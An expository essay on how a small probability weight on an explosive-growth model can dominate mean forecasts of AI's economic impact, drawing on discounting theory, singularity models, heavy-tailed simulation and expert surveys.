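# When a Small Chance of Explosive Growth Decides an Expected-Value Estimate of AI

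## How a 3 percent weight can supply almost all of an average

Forecasts of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on growth models with very different predictions. One family of models extends the trend since 1900, in which output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year. Another family treats AI as a substitute for human workers, so that more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output, and growth speeds up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the two and defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's pace. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) tightens the definition by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest earlier level, so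 a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

Based on the historical data alone, Davidson thought it right to put some weight on both stories. This is natural when we don't know which model is correct, but it means that a model that is very probably wrong can supply nearly all of the forecast.

### Averages, weights and quantiles

The *expected value*, or mean, of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket that pays 100 dollars with probability 3 percent, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 3 dollars. A *model weight* is the probability a forecaster gives to a particular growth model being correct. A *mixture forecast* combines several models according to their weights.

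A *quantile* is the outcome below which a given share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50 percent quantile. The lottery ticket's median payout is zero. Raising the prize to a million dollars lifts the expected value to 30,000 dollars, because the mean depends on the size of the outcomes. The median stays at zero because a quantile depends on their order, which the larger prize doesn't change.

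A *utility function* assigns each outcome, such as a level of consumption, a number for how good it is. Decision theorists usually recommend averaging utility instead of money or output. Someone who averages output directly in effect assumes that the thousandth unit does as much good as the first. Under a utility function that flattens out or has a ceiling, the thousandth unit does less good.

### The running example

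Suppose world output is 1 today. In an ordinary-growth model, which gets a weight of 97 percent, output grows 2 percent a year. In an explosive-growth model, which gets a weight of 3 percent, it grows 30 percent a year. The weights are only illustrative.

Both curves are exponential, meaning output grows by a constant percentage each year. In continuous time, dY/dt = gY, where Y is output and g is the growth rate, and the solution is Y(t) = Y(0)·e^(gt). With yearly compounding, output after t years is 1.02^t times its starting level in the ordinary model and 1.3^t times in the explosive one.

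| Years from now | Ordinary model | Explosive model | Mean of the mixture | Explosive model's share of the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 1.60 | 26% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 190 | 7.14 | 80% | 1.49 |
| 30 | 1.81 | 2,620 | 80.4 | 98% | 1.81 |

The 30-year mean is 0.97 × 1.81 + 0.03 × 2,620, or 1.76 + 78.6, which is about 80. The model with 97 percent of the probability contributes only 1.76 of that total. The two contributions are equal at about 14 years, and after that the explosive model supplies most of the mean.

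No model in the mixture predicts anything near the average of 80, which is more than forty times the ordinary outcome and about a thirtieth of the explosive one. The median and every other quantile up to the 97th percentile lie on the ordinary curve, and all higher quantiles are 2,620.

The path of the mean is misleading too. The mean grows about 2.8 percent in the first year, but its growth rate reaches about 9 percent a year by year 10, 24 percent by year 20 and 29 percent by year 30. The rate rises because the explosive model makes up more and more of the mean, not because growth accelerates in either model. Someone shown only this path would probably read it as a forecast of gradual acceleration.

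### Why the fastest exponential takes over

The same thing happens with any number of exponential models. Let model i have weight p_i and growth rate g_i, and let model 1 be the fastest. The mean after t years is the sum of the terms p_i·e^(g_i·t). Taking the fastest model's term outside a bracket gives

mean = p_1·e^(g_1·t) × (1 + the sum over the other models of (p_i/p_1)·e^(−(g_1 − g_i)·t)).

Every exponent left in the bracket is negative, since g_1 is larger than every other g_i. The bracket therefore shrinks towards 1 as t grows, and the fastest model's share of the mean approaches 100 percent. The weights affect only how long this takes. With two models the contributions are equal at

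t = ln(p_2/p_1) / (g_1 − g_2).

In the running example, the crossover comes after ln(97/3) divided by ln(1.3/1.02), or 14.3 years. Because this time depends on the logarithm of the weight, each tenfold cut in the weight delays the crossover by only about nine and a half years. The crossover comes at about 24 years with a weight of 0.3 percent, and at about 57 years with a weight of one in a million.

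The term with the largest exponent dominates a sum of exponentials, which Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) call the Laplace principle in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They study an investor whose wealth grows through many random shocks, with unusual histories becoming rarer as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a particular mix of good and bad years multiplies wealth by e^(rT) over T years and has a probability of about e^(−IT). Its contribution to mean wealth is then about e^((r − I)T), so the mix with the largest r − I, which is generally luckier than the typical mix, supplies nearly all of the mean at long horizons.

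A model weight is a more extreme case because it does not shrink with time. The 3 percent in the running example is the same over ten years or a hundred, so there is no rate of decay to subtract. If instead each year separately had a 3 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 97 percent chance of 2 percent growth, expected growth would be 2.84 percent a year, and mean output after 30 years would be only 2.3 times its starting level. Thirty fast years in a row would still multiply output by 2,620, but their probability would be about 2 in 10^46. The mean of 80 in the running example depends on all the fast years occurring together, as uncertainty between two models implies.

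### The same mathematics in discounting

Economists met this effect decades ago when working out how to value benefits in the distant future. A discount rate is the interest rate used to convert a future benefit into its worth today. At a constant rate r, a dollar arriving in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars now, a number called the discount factor. Over centuries, small differences in r change that value enormously, and nobody knows what the interest rate will be in two hundred years.

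Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered several scenarios, each with a probability and a long-run interest rate. The key step was to average the discount factors across scenarios, not the rates. The average factor is a weighted sum of decaying exponentials, and the term with the lowest rate decays most slowly. By the same division as before, the share of any other scenario j relative to the lowest-rate scenario, scenario 1, is (p_j/p_1)·e^(−(r_j − r_1)·t), which goes to zero as t grows. The effective discount rate therefore starts near the probability-weighted average of the rates and falls towards the lowest one.

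This argument also works only if low interest rates could persist. Weitzman defended it by noting that even if rates return to a long-run average, we are uncertain what that average is, and this uncertainty does not disappear over time. If low rates last for a very long time but not forever, the result holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia.

The UK and France have both put this algebra into practice by adopting discount rates that fall as the time horizon lengthens, an approach that grew out of Weitzman's work (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014, *Declining Discount Rates*).

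Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, then showed that an equally plausible average gives the opposite advice. In his example, half of a group of experts expect capital to earn 5 percent a year for the long run, and the other half expect it to earn nothing. A planner must decide whether to put a dollar into a project that earns a certain 1 percent a year. After 200 years, the project would pay about 7 dollars, while the capital market would pay either 1 dollar or about 17,000 dollars, an average of roughly 8,600. That average is about 1,200 times what the project pays, so a planner who goes by average future value should reject the project. (Gollier's text gives a factor of 2,363, which is the ratio for the 5 percent outcome alone.)

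Averaging discount factors leads to the opposite conclusion, even with the same experts and probabilities. The factor is 1 if the pessimists are right and almost zero if the optimists are, so the average is very close to one half. A 7-dollar payoff in 200 years is then worth more than 3.50 dollars today, and the planner should accept. The average of future values is equivalent to a constant annual rate of about 4.6 percent, and the average of discount factors to about 0.35 percent.

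Gollier wrote of Weitzman and himself, "I believe that we are both wrong". Neither average is based on anyone's actual preferences. Averaging future values implicitly places all the risk on the future generation, while averaging present values places it on the current one.

Gollier and Weitzman later resolved the dispute together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They weighted each scenario by marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption to the people living in it. If capital has earned 5 percent for two centuries, those people are rich and an extra unit benefits them little, which offsets the enormous future values in that scenario. With this weighting, both methods give the same discount rate, which declines towards the lowest possible value. The proof assumes that differences in the productivity of capital are permanent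 and that people learn the true rate just after the investment decision.

I think the lesson carries over directly to forecasts of AI.

A mean of future output averages future values, so the highest growth rate dominates it. It does not account for how much an extra unit of output would matter to people who already have 2,620 times today's output.

### Models that reach infinity

Some models in the literature grow faster than exponentially. Such growth is called *superexponential*, and its percentage rate itself keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A), where A is the capability of AI systems. Its solution is A(t) = A(0)^(e^t). Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6, 168 and 1.1 million after one, two and three units of time, but it stays finite at every date.

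Other superexponential curves have a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which the curve reaches infinity. The standard formula is dA/dt = k·A^(1+ε), with k and ε both positive, and the singularity comes at t* = 1/(ε·k·A(0)^ε). With ε = 1 the curve is a hyperbola. If output on this curve starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 percent a year, the singularity comes at year 50. Output is 2 at year 25, 2.5 at year 30, 10 at year 45 and 100 at year 49.5.

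Davidson reports that a power law fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentioned that date a month before it arrived. The date has now passed without the population becoming infinite. According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity even in 1960. Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes in one either; they expect the model to stop matching reality somewhere before t*.

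A mean includes no such allowance. If a model reaches infinity before the forecast date, it contributes its weight times infinity, so the mean is infinite at any positive weight. With a weight of 1 percent, the hyperbola above adds 0.025 to the mean at year 30, which is too little to notice. At year 50 it makes the mean infinite, as would a weight of one in a billion. Yet the hyperbola stays below the 30 percent exponential until less than an hour before the singularity, and the infinite mean comes entirely from the part of the curve that the model's users trust least.

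Averaging the logarithm of output does not help, because the logarithm of infinity is also infinite. Li and colleagues make this point about a model in which improvements to AI arrive at random times, and arrive faster as capability rises. Improvements can always happen to arrive in very quick succession, so if the feedback is strong enough to produce an explosion, there is some probability, however small, of one before any future date. The mean of log capability is therefore infinite at every future date. The median stays finite until an explosion by that date is more likely than not.

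### Averaging dates instead of levels

Forecasters often ask when something will happen instead of how large it will be, and in that case the ordinary-growth model supplies almost all of the average. In the running example, output reaches ten times today's level after 8.8 years under explosive growth and after 116 years under ordinary growth. The mean waiting time is 0.97 × 116 + 0.03 × 8.8, or about 113 years. With its 3 percent weight, the explosive model supplies only about a quarter of a year of that mean, although it supplies 98 percent of mean output in year 30.

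Like a model that reaches infinity, a model in which an event never happens can make an average infinite. One example is the mean date when annual growth first reaches 30 percent. Growth never reaches that rate in the ordinary model, so the mean date is infinite. It stays infinite even if the weights are swapped, with 97 percent on explosive growth and 3 percent on ordinary growth. A forecaster can get a finite number by dropping the "never" cases, but that number is the mean date *if* the event happens, which can be much earlier than the overall median.

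The average waiting time for an explosion can be infinite even after dropping the cases that never explode. In the model of Li and colleagues, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε measures how far the feedback exceeds the strength needed to explode. Under their illustrative spread of feedback strengths, the probability of an explosion is 74 percent. Among the cases that do explode, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7.4 percent chance of more than ten. The mean wait in these cases is infinite because values of ε just above zero give very long waits, and the probability of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the mean to be finite.

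## Testing whether one growth model controls the result

A published estimate often gives only a mean and perhaps a range, without showing how much each growth model contributes. Anyone with the models and their weights can work this out. Six checks are worth running, roughly from least to most effort: splitting the mean by model, dropping each model in turn, halving and doubling the weight of the fastest-growing model, changing the horizon, changing any cap on growth or output, and rerunning any simulation with more random draws.

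The table shows what happens to the 30-year forecast in the running example.

| Change | Mean output | Median output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 1.81 |
| Drop the explosive model | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Halve its weight to 1.5% | 41.1 | 1.81 |
| Double its weight to 6% | 159 | 1.81 |
| Shorten the horizon to 20 years | 7.14 | 1.49 |
| Lengthen the horizon to 40 years | 1,086 | 2.21 |
| Cap output at 100 | 4.76 | 1.81 |
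| Cap output at 1,000 | 31.8 | 1.81 |
| Raise ordinary growth to 3% a year | 81.0 | 2.43 |

### Reading the results

A model's share of the mean rarely equals its weight, and a 6 percent share for a model with a 3 percent weight is not a concern. The result is a problem when a model's share is many times its weight and more than half of the total, like the explosive model's 98 percent share in the running example.

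Dropping a model means giving its weight to other models, and the result depends on which ones receive it. Suppose the 97 percent is split between two models, with 67 percent on growth of 2 percent a year and 30 percent on growth of 3 percent. If we drop the 3 percent model and scale up the other weights in proportion, the mean rises from 81 to 114 because the explosive model's weight rises from 3 to 4.3 percent. This makes the dropped model look more important than it is. If we instead give its weight to the nearest remaining model, the mean changes by about 0.2 percent. Dropping the explosive model in the same way cuts the mean to 2.0. It's a bad sign when removing one model changes the mean fortyfold and removing any other barely changes it.

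Halving and doubling the weight on explosive growth shows how precisely a forecaster must choose it. The mean rises from 41 to 159 as the weight rises from 1.5 to 6 percent, almost in proportion, yet few people could say why their weight should be 3 percent rather than either of those values. Raising ordinary growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, which would be a huge revision to a long-run economic forecast, changes the mean by less than 1 percent. The sensitivity to the weight matters only if the decision changes between 1.5 and 6 percent.

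The horizon check compares how fast the mean grows with how fast its fastest-growing model grows. The mean rises by a factor of 4.5 between years 10 and 20, 11 between years 20 and 30, and 13.5 between years 30 and 40, while the explosive model rises by a factor of 13.8 every decade. Once the two factors are nearly equal, the mean is little more than the explosive model's value multiplied by its weight. People often choose a horizon, such as 2050, for convenience, but if a conclusion reverses between 20 and 30 years, the choice of horizon needs a better justification.

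A cap is an upper limit that a forecaster puts on output or growth, sometimes for a physical reason and sometimes only to limit the effect of outliers. A mean that rises with the cap is a bad sign, and here it does so between caps of 100 and 1,000. A cap can also hide the problem. Limiting growth to 10 percent a year lowers the 30-year mean to 2.3 and the explosive model's share to 23 percent, but the forecast looks much better only because the cap has removed the explosive growth. So the other checks need repeating with the cap raised or removed.

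### Why a simulated mean may never settle

Many forecasts put probability distributions on uncertain parameters instead of using a few fixed growth rates. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws parameter values at random, computes output for each draw and averages the results. The average normally differs a little from run to run. If the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is finite, using four times as many draws halves the typical error.

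If we simulate the running example by drawing one of the two models each time, the typical error in the 30-year mean is about 45 with 100 draws, 14 with 1,000 and 4.5 with 10,000. About one in twenty 100-draw runs contains no explosive draw. Such a run gives a mean of 1.81 and no apparent error, so a low mean with little apparent error isn't very reassuring when it comes from a small simulation.

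*Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations* (2025) gives an example of bad reruns in quantum physics. Several runs had much larger error bars than others with the same number of samples, and their means were far from the true value. The measured variance increased erratically as the sample grew, instead of converging.

Growth models with a finite-time singularity can easily produce this behaviour. If output starts at 1, the standard curve from the previous section is

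Y(t) = (1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε),

where t* is the blow-up date and ε measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Nobody knows t*, so a simulation draws it from a distribution. Let T be the forecast horizon, and suppose the probability density of t* is positive at T and just after it. Any draw with t* at or before T has infinite output by the horizon. A forecaster might discard these draws as failures of the model and average the rest.

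Unfortunately, the rest include draws that blow up just *after* the horizon. Let s = t* − T be the gap. Then 1 − T/t* equals s/t*, so output at the horizon is (t*/s)^(1/ε), which is larger than (T/s)^(1/ε). If the density of t* is at least c for all gaps up to some length δ, these draws contribute at least

c · T^(1/ε) · ∫₀^δ s^(−1/ε) ds

to the mean. When ε is above 1, the integral is finite and equals δ^(1 − 1/ε)/(1 − 1/ε). When ε equals 1, the integrand is 1/s, and its integral is a logarithm that grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. Below 1 it diverges faster. **The mean is therefore infinite whenever ε is at most 1, even after discarding every draw that has already blown up.** Discarding draws only rescales the remaining probabilities by a finite factor.

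We can also see this from the tail of the distribution. For large y, output exceeds y when the gap is shorter than about T·y^(−ε), so the density of output falls as y^(−(1 + ε)). *A tail-regression estimator for heavy-tailed distributions of known tail indices* (2019) gives the general rule that a density falling as y^(−μ) has no well-defined mean if μ is 2 or less, and no well-defined variance if μ is 3 or less. Here μ is 1 + ε, so the variance is infinite for any ε up to 2.

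Suppose ε = 1, the horizon is 30 years, and the blow-up date is equally likely to fall anywhere between years 20 and 70. A fifth of the draws blow up before the horizon, and we discard them. Median output among the rest is 2.5. A draw that blows up one day after the horizon has output of about 11,000. A run of 1,000 retained draws has roughly a one in fifteen chance of including a draw at least that close to the horizon, and one such draw adds 11 or more to the average.

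A typical run gives an average of about 7.5 with 1,000 draws and 12.7 with a million. Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 1.7, and the typical average keeps growing without limit. This drift is easy to miss because doubling the draws typically adds only 0.5. The problem is more obvious with ε = 0.5, where the typical average rises roughly in proportion to the number of draws.

When ε is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the simulated average approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as many draws at ε = 1.5, and 64 times as many at ε = 1.2. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) plotted 100 simulations of a quantity with a finite mean and infinite variance. The running averages still made big jumps after 100,000 draws, even though the example used only two ordinary exponential distributions.

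They also offer a test based on the largest draws instead of the average. It fits the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for tails, to the top 300 out of 10,000 draws and estimates its shape parameter, k. A true k of 0.5 or more means infinite variance, and 1 or more means an infinite mean. In their experiments, estimates of the mean became unreliable once the estimated k passed 0.7. For the blow-up curve, k is 1/ε.

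*Pareto diagnostics*, a tutorial for the Stan statistical software, shows why such a test is useful. It takes 4,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. The usual convergence checks all look good, and the software reports a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5. That standard error is meaningless, because any finite sample has a finite variance even when the distribution does not. The estimated k is 1.0, and the estimated number of draws needed for a trustworthy mean is infinite. Quantiles of the same draws are still usable.

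Some means are finite but impractical to estimate reliably by simulation. If the explosive model's continuous growth rate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its mean output after 30 years is 90 times its median, and half of that mean comes from the highest 0.13 percent of draws. A run of 1,000 draws will contain only one or two of these on average, so the estimated mean depends heavily on whether they turn up.

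### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026) surveyed five groups about the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants gave their best guesses for growth and the probabilities they assigned to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast growth again under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

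On average, economists assigned a probability of 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. Their median for rapid progress was 10 percent. The next table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), with the industry and policy groups combined as AI experts.

| Group | All things considered, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
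|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 14 percent is a probability of rapid progress in what AI can do. Using it as a weight on explosive growth would be a mistake, because the same economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year around 2050 in that scenario. Their median 90th-percentile forecast was 7 percent.

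Splitting the mean by scenario shows how much it depends on the growth rate assumed for rapid progress. If the economists' median growth rates for 2045–49 (2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.8 under moderate and 3.5 under rapid) each lasted 20 years, mean output, weighted by the scenario probabilities, would be about 1.7 times its starting level. The rapid scenario would supply 17 percent of that mean, not much more than its probability. If rapid progress meant growth of 30 percent a year instead, mean output would be 28 times its starting level, and the rapid scenario would supply 95 percent of it.

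The survey's headline numbers are medians across participants, so a few extreme answers barely affect them. Karger and colleagues also built pooled distributions by fitting a curve to each person's percentiles and averaging the curves. They capped growth at 10 percent a year in these distributions to stop outliers from distorting the variance. The cap is reasonable for studying disagreement, which was their purpose, but the 90th percentile for AI experts reached it, and some experts forecast growth well above it. Anyone estimating mean output from these data would need the uncapped answers.

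The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports somewhat higher forecasts from a newer panel, surveyed in June and July 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5 percent a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent.

### One forecaster among 38

One superforecaster in the 2026 survey has publicly disagreed with the rest. Bayesian Investor's blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives a median forecast of 32 percent annual US growth from 2030 to 2050, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 11 and 85 percent. These numbers come from a parallel survey the blogger answered in February 2026, because the blogger had no record of their answers to the main one. The blogger forecasts such fast growth because they expect AI to remove the limits that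 labour supply puts on it.

An invented panel, separate from the survey, illustrates how one such answer can affect an average. Suppose 37 forecasters predict growth of 2.5 percent a year for 20 years and one predicts 32 percent. The average growth rate is 3.3 percent, only slightly above the majority's forecast. But over 20 years, output grows by a factor of 1.64 at 2.5 percent and by a factor of 258 at 32 percent. The mean of these multiples across the panel is about 8.4, which implies growth of 11 percent a year. Nobody on the panel forecast anything close to that rate, and the lone high forecaster accounts for 81 percent of the mean multiple with a weight of 2.6 percent.

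The order of the calculation therefore matters. The panel's mean output multiple over 20 years is 8.4, calculated by compounding each forecast before averaging. Averaging the rates before compounding gives 1.9.

Here too, the mean multiple depends on the cap. It falls to 2.6 if the organisers limit every answer to 20 percent a year, and to 1.8 if the limit is 10 percent. One reason to use 20 percent is that an economist in the survey, quoted by Bayesian Investor, entered that figure to represent "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

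The calculations so far use a single growth rate for the lone forecaster, which greatly understates that forecaster's effect on the average. A 90th percentile of 85 percent a year means a one-in-ten chance that output grows at least 220,000-fold in 20 years. That chance adds at least 22,000 to the forecaster's own mean growth multiple and about 580 to the panel's. The panel's implied growth rate then rises to at least 37 percent a year, even though 37 of the 38 members expect 2.5 percent. More than 98 percent of the lower bound on the panel's mean multiple comes from an outcome that the panel as a whole gives a probability of about 0.26 percent.

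### Averaging probabilities and averaging stakes

Output has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. This makes an average probability of catastrophe much harder for one model to control. In the running example it is

0.97 × q_o + 0.03 × q_e,

where q_o and q_e are the probabilities of catastrophe under ordinary and explosive growth. Even if explosive growth made catastrophe certain, it would add only 3 percentage points. If the ordinary model gives 10 percent, the total lies between 9.7 and 12.7 percent whatever anyone believes about the explosive one.

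The explosive model can still supply most of the total if the ordinary model gives a far smaller probability. If q_e is 20 percent and q_o is 0.01 percent, the total is about 0.61 percent, and 98 percent of that comes from the explosive model. The explosive model supplies more than half of the total only when q_e is over 32 times q_o, which is impossible once q_o exceeds about 3.1 percent.

The same limit applies to a panel of forecasters. Bayesian Investor gave rapid AI progress a 49 percent probability, far above the superforecasters' average of 12.6 percent. In a group of 38, one answer of 49 percent contributes only 1.3 percentage points to the average.

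Multiplying probabilities by stakes can make the explosive model dominate again. Suppose both models assign a 10 percent probability to catastrophe in year 30, and catastrophe would destroy all output. The explosive model then contributes 3 percent of the average probability, which is its weight. But it contributes 98 percent of the expected loss of output, even though the probabilities are the same, because output that year is 2,620 units in the explosive model and 1.81 in the ordinary one.

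If the stakes are the same in both models, such as the lives of the eight billion people now alive, multiplying each model's risk by the stakes doesn't change its share of the total. But the explosive model may still determine the decision while contributing only a small part of the average risk. An extra 3 percentage points of risk to eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any precaution. It helps to report the probability and the stakes under each model separately before multiplying them.

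## Setting the weight on explosive growth

So far, the running example has simply assumed a 3 percent weight. A forecaster who has to choose one usually starts with a *prior*, the probability of each model before looking at the data, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the explosive model ÷ probability of the data under the ordinary model).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A weight of 3 percent means odds of 3 to 97. If the data are ten times as probable under the explosive model as under the alternative, the odds become 30 to 97 and the weight rises to 24 percent. But two growth models can predict nearly the same thing for decades, and during that time the ratio stays close to 1 and the weight barely changes.

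### Two curves with almost the same past

The hyperbola from the first section starts at the ordinary growth rate but reaches infinity in year 50. After ten years, output is 1.25 on the hyperbola and 1.22 in the ordinary model. Annual growth is then 2.5 percent and 2 percent respectively, a gap that an ordinary recession would hide.

Suppose booms and recessions push annual growth away from its trend at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the data fall exactly on one of the two curves, the likelihood ratio in favour of that curve is

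exp(the sum over years of d² / (2 × 1.5²)),

where d is the difference between the two predicted growth rates that year, in percentage points. The table starts with a 3 percent weight on the hyperbola.

| Years of data | Growth on the hyperbola | Likelihood ratio | Weight if the data follow the hyperbola | Weight if the data follow the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1 | 3% | 3% |
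| 10 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 7.4 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 4.0% | 157 | 83% | 0.02% |

After a decade, even people whose economy really is following the hyperbolic path would give that path a weight of only 3.5 percent, almost all of it from their prior. The evidence becomes strong only around year 25, halfway to the singularity.

Growth of 30 percent a year is much easier to test. One year of ordinary growth would rule out a model in which the explosion has already started, so any remaining weight must be on models in which growth takes off later. Until the take-off, such a model predicts the same growth as the ordinary model, so the only evidence against it is that growth has not taken off yet. If a forecaster spreads the 3 percent evenly over take-off dates in the next 30 years, ten years without a take-off reduce it to about 2 percent. The running example starts the fast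 growth immediately only to keep the arithmetic short.

### A prior from twelve thousand years of output

One place to look for a prior is the history of growth itself. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at 1.6 billion dollars a year, which is 4 million people living on a subsistence income of 400 dollars each, and ends at 73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars). In simplified form, the model is

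growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is output, s measures how strongly reinvestment drives growth and δ is a constant for depreciation. The exponent B determines whether growth speeds up. With B at zero the growth rate is constant apart from the shocks, and with B above zero it rises as output rises. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring δ, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

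Roodman included random shocks partly in the hope that they would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but explosion remained almost certain. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, and the median explosion year is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the same work, gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either side of the median. Roodman notes in a footnote that the simulations allow for random events and imprecise parameters, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

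In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which looks like a very good fit. The model does worse on a stricter test, which compares each observation with a forecast from earlier data only. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and the four observations since 1990 were all low relative to theirs. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

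Recent world growth has been well below what the curve implies. Close to the explosion date, output on a curve of this kind grows at about 1/(B × years remaining). With B at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, that is 6.7 percent in 2020 and 8.7 percent in 2026, compared with actual world growth of around 3 percent.

The explosion date has also moved. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years pushed it back by 16. (The paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but it is still the June 2020 text with data ending in 2019, so 2047 isn't a fresh estimate.)

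Other reasonable choices give different dates. Including rough output figures back to a million BCE moves the median to 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are for every ten years or every year. Fitting the same equation to world population gives a median explosion date of 2175, and fitting it to output per person gives one before 6600 BCE.

I don't think anyone should use this model's near-certainty of explosive growth as a weight. But the model does suggest that growth has changed greatly before, so a prior close to zero on another such change would need a good argument.

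### The population forecast that expired

In 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues forecast that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but the forecast failed long before that date. On a simple hyperbola ending in 2026, population growth should have been 1.7 percent a year in 1968 and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent, as Roodman notes, and has since halved. Because growth in 1968 was faster than the hyperbola required, anyone checking the forecast that year would have concluded that it was holding up very well.

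A growth curve can fit historical data closely and still fail as a forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world population from 1 to 1973 CE, and the curve accounts for 99.91 percent of the variation. A similar hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 1987, accounts for 99.56 percent of the variation in world GDP over the same period, although the paper prefers a different curve for GDP.

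These failures are good evidence against extending a curve without asking what produces it, but much weaker evidence against explosive growth from AI, which would come from a different mechanism. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in those countries has been roughly constant since 1900, as we would expect from this explanation.

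AI could restore the loop if output can buy more AI workers, just as it once fed more people. No model of that kind predicted infinite population in 2026, so the failure of that prediction hardly changes how likely such a model is to be right. A forecaster who had put some weight on an explosion through *population* growth should remove that weight.

### Building a probability from arguments

Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more by multiplying two judgments. He saw a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that growth would be explosive if it did. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance of a slowdown in which, by 2100, the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

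The probability of human-level AI was very uncertain. Davidson cites a colleague's estimate of 80 percent by 2100 and his own earlier estimate of about 20 percent, which was based on comparisons with other technologies. Multiplying each by a third gives a range of roughly 7 to 27 percent.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Much of their case rests on *increasing returns*, where doubling all inputs, including technology, more than doubles output. Their basic model is

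Y = A·K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which includes AI workers. If a country can simply build a second copy of its economy, β is 1. Research also raises A, though with diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates towards a singularity if β plus the returns to research is greater than 1. Using an estimate of 0.32 for those returns in the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu find that any β above 0.68 is enough.

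They also give an argument that doesn't assume any new technology. If running an AI worker costs about $15,000 a year, and people save at least a fifth of output, the stock of AI workers can grow fast enough for output to rise 30 percent a year. That cost depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

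Despite such permissive conditions, Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth only even odds, because the calculation applies growth models far outside the circumstances in which economists have tested them, and because regulation or bottlenecks might intervene. They thought regulation alone was unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Both estimates are now dated. Progress in AI since 2021 is a reason to raise the probability that human-level systems arrive this century, but it is much weaker evidence about how such systems would affect output. The economists surveyed in 2025–26 expected only modest growth even after rapid progress. If we became certain that human-level AI would arrive in time but kept Davidson's one-third, his 10 percent would rise only to about 33 percent.

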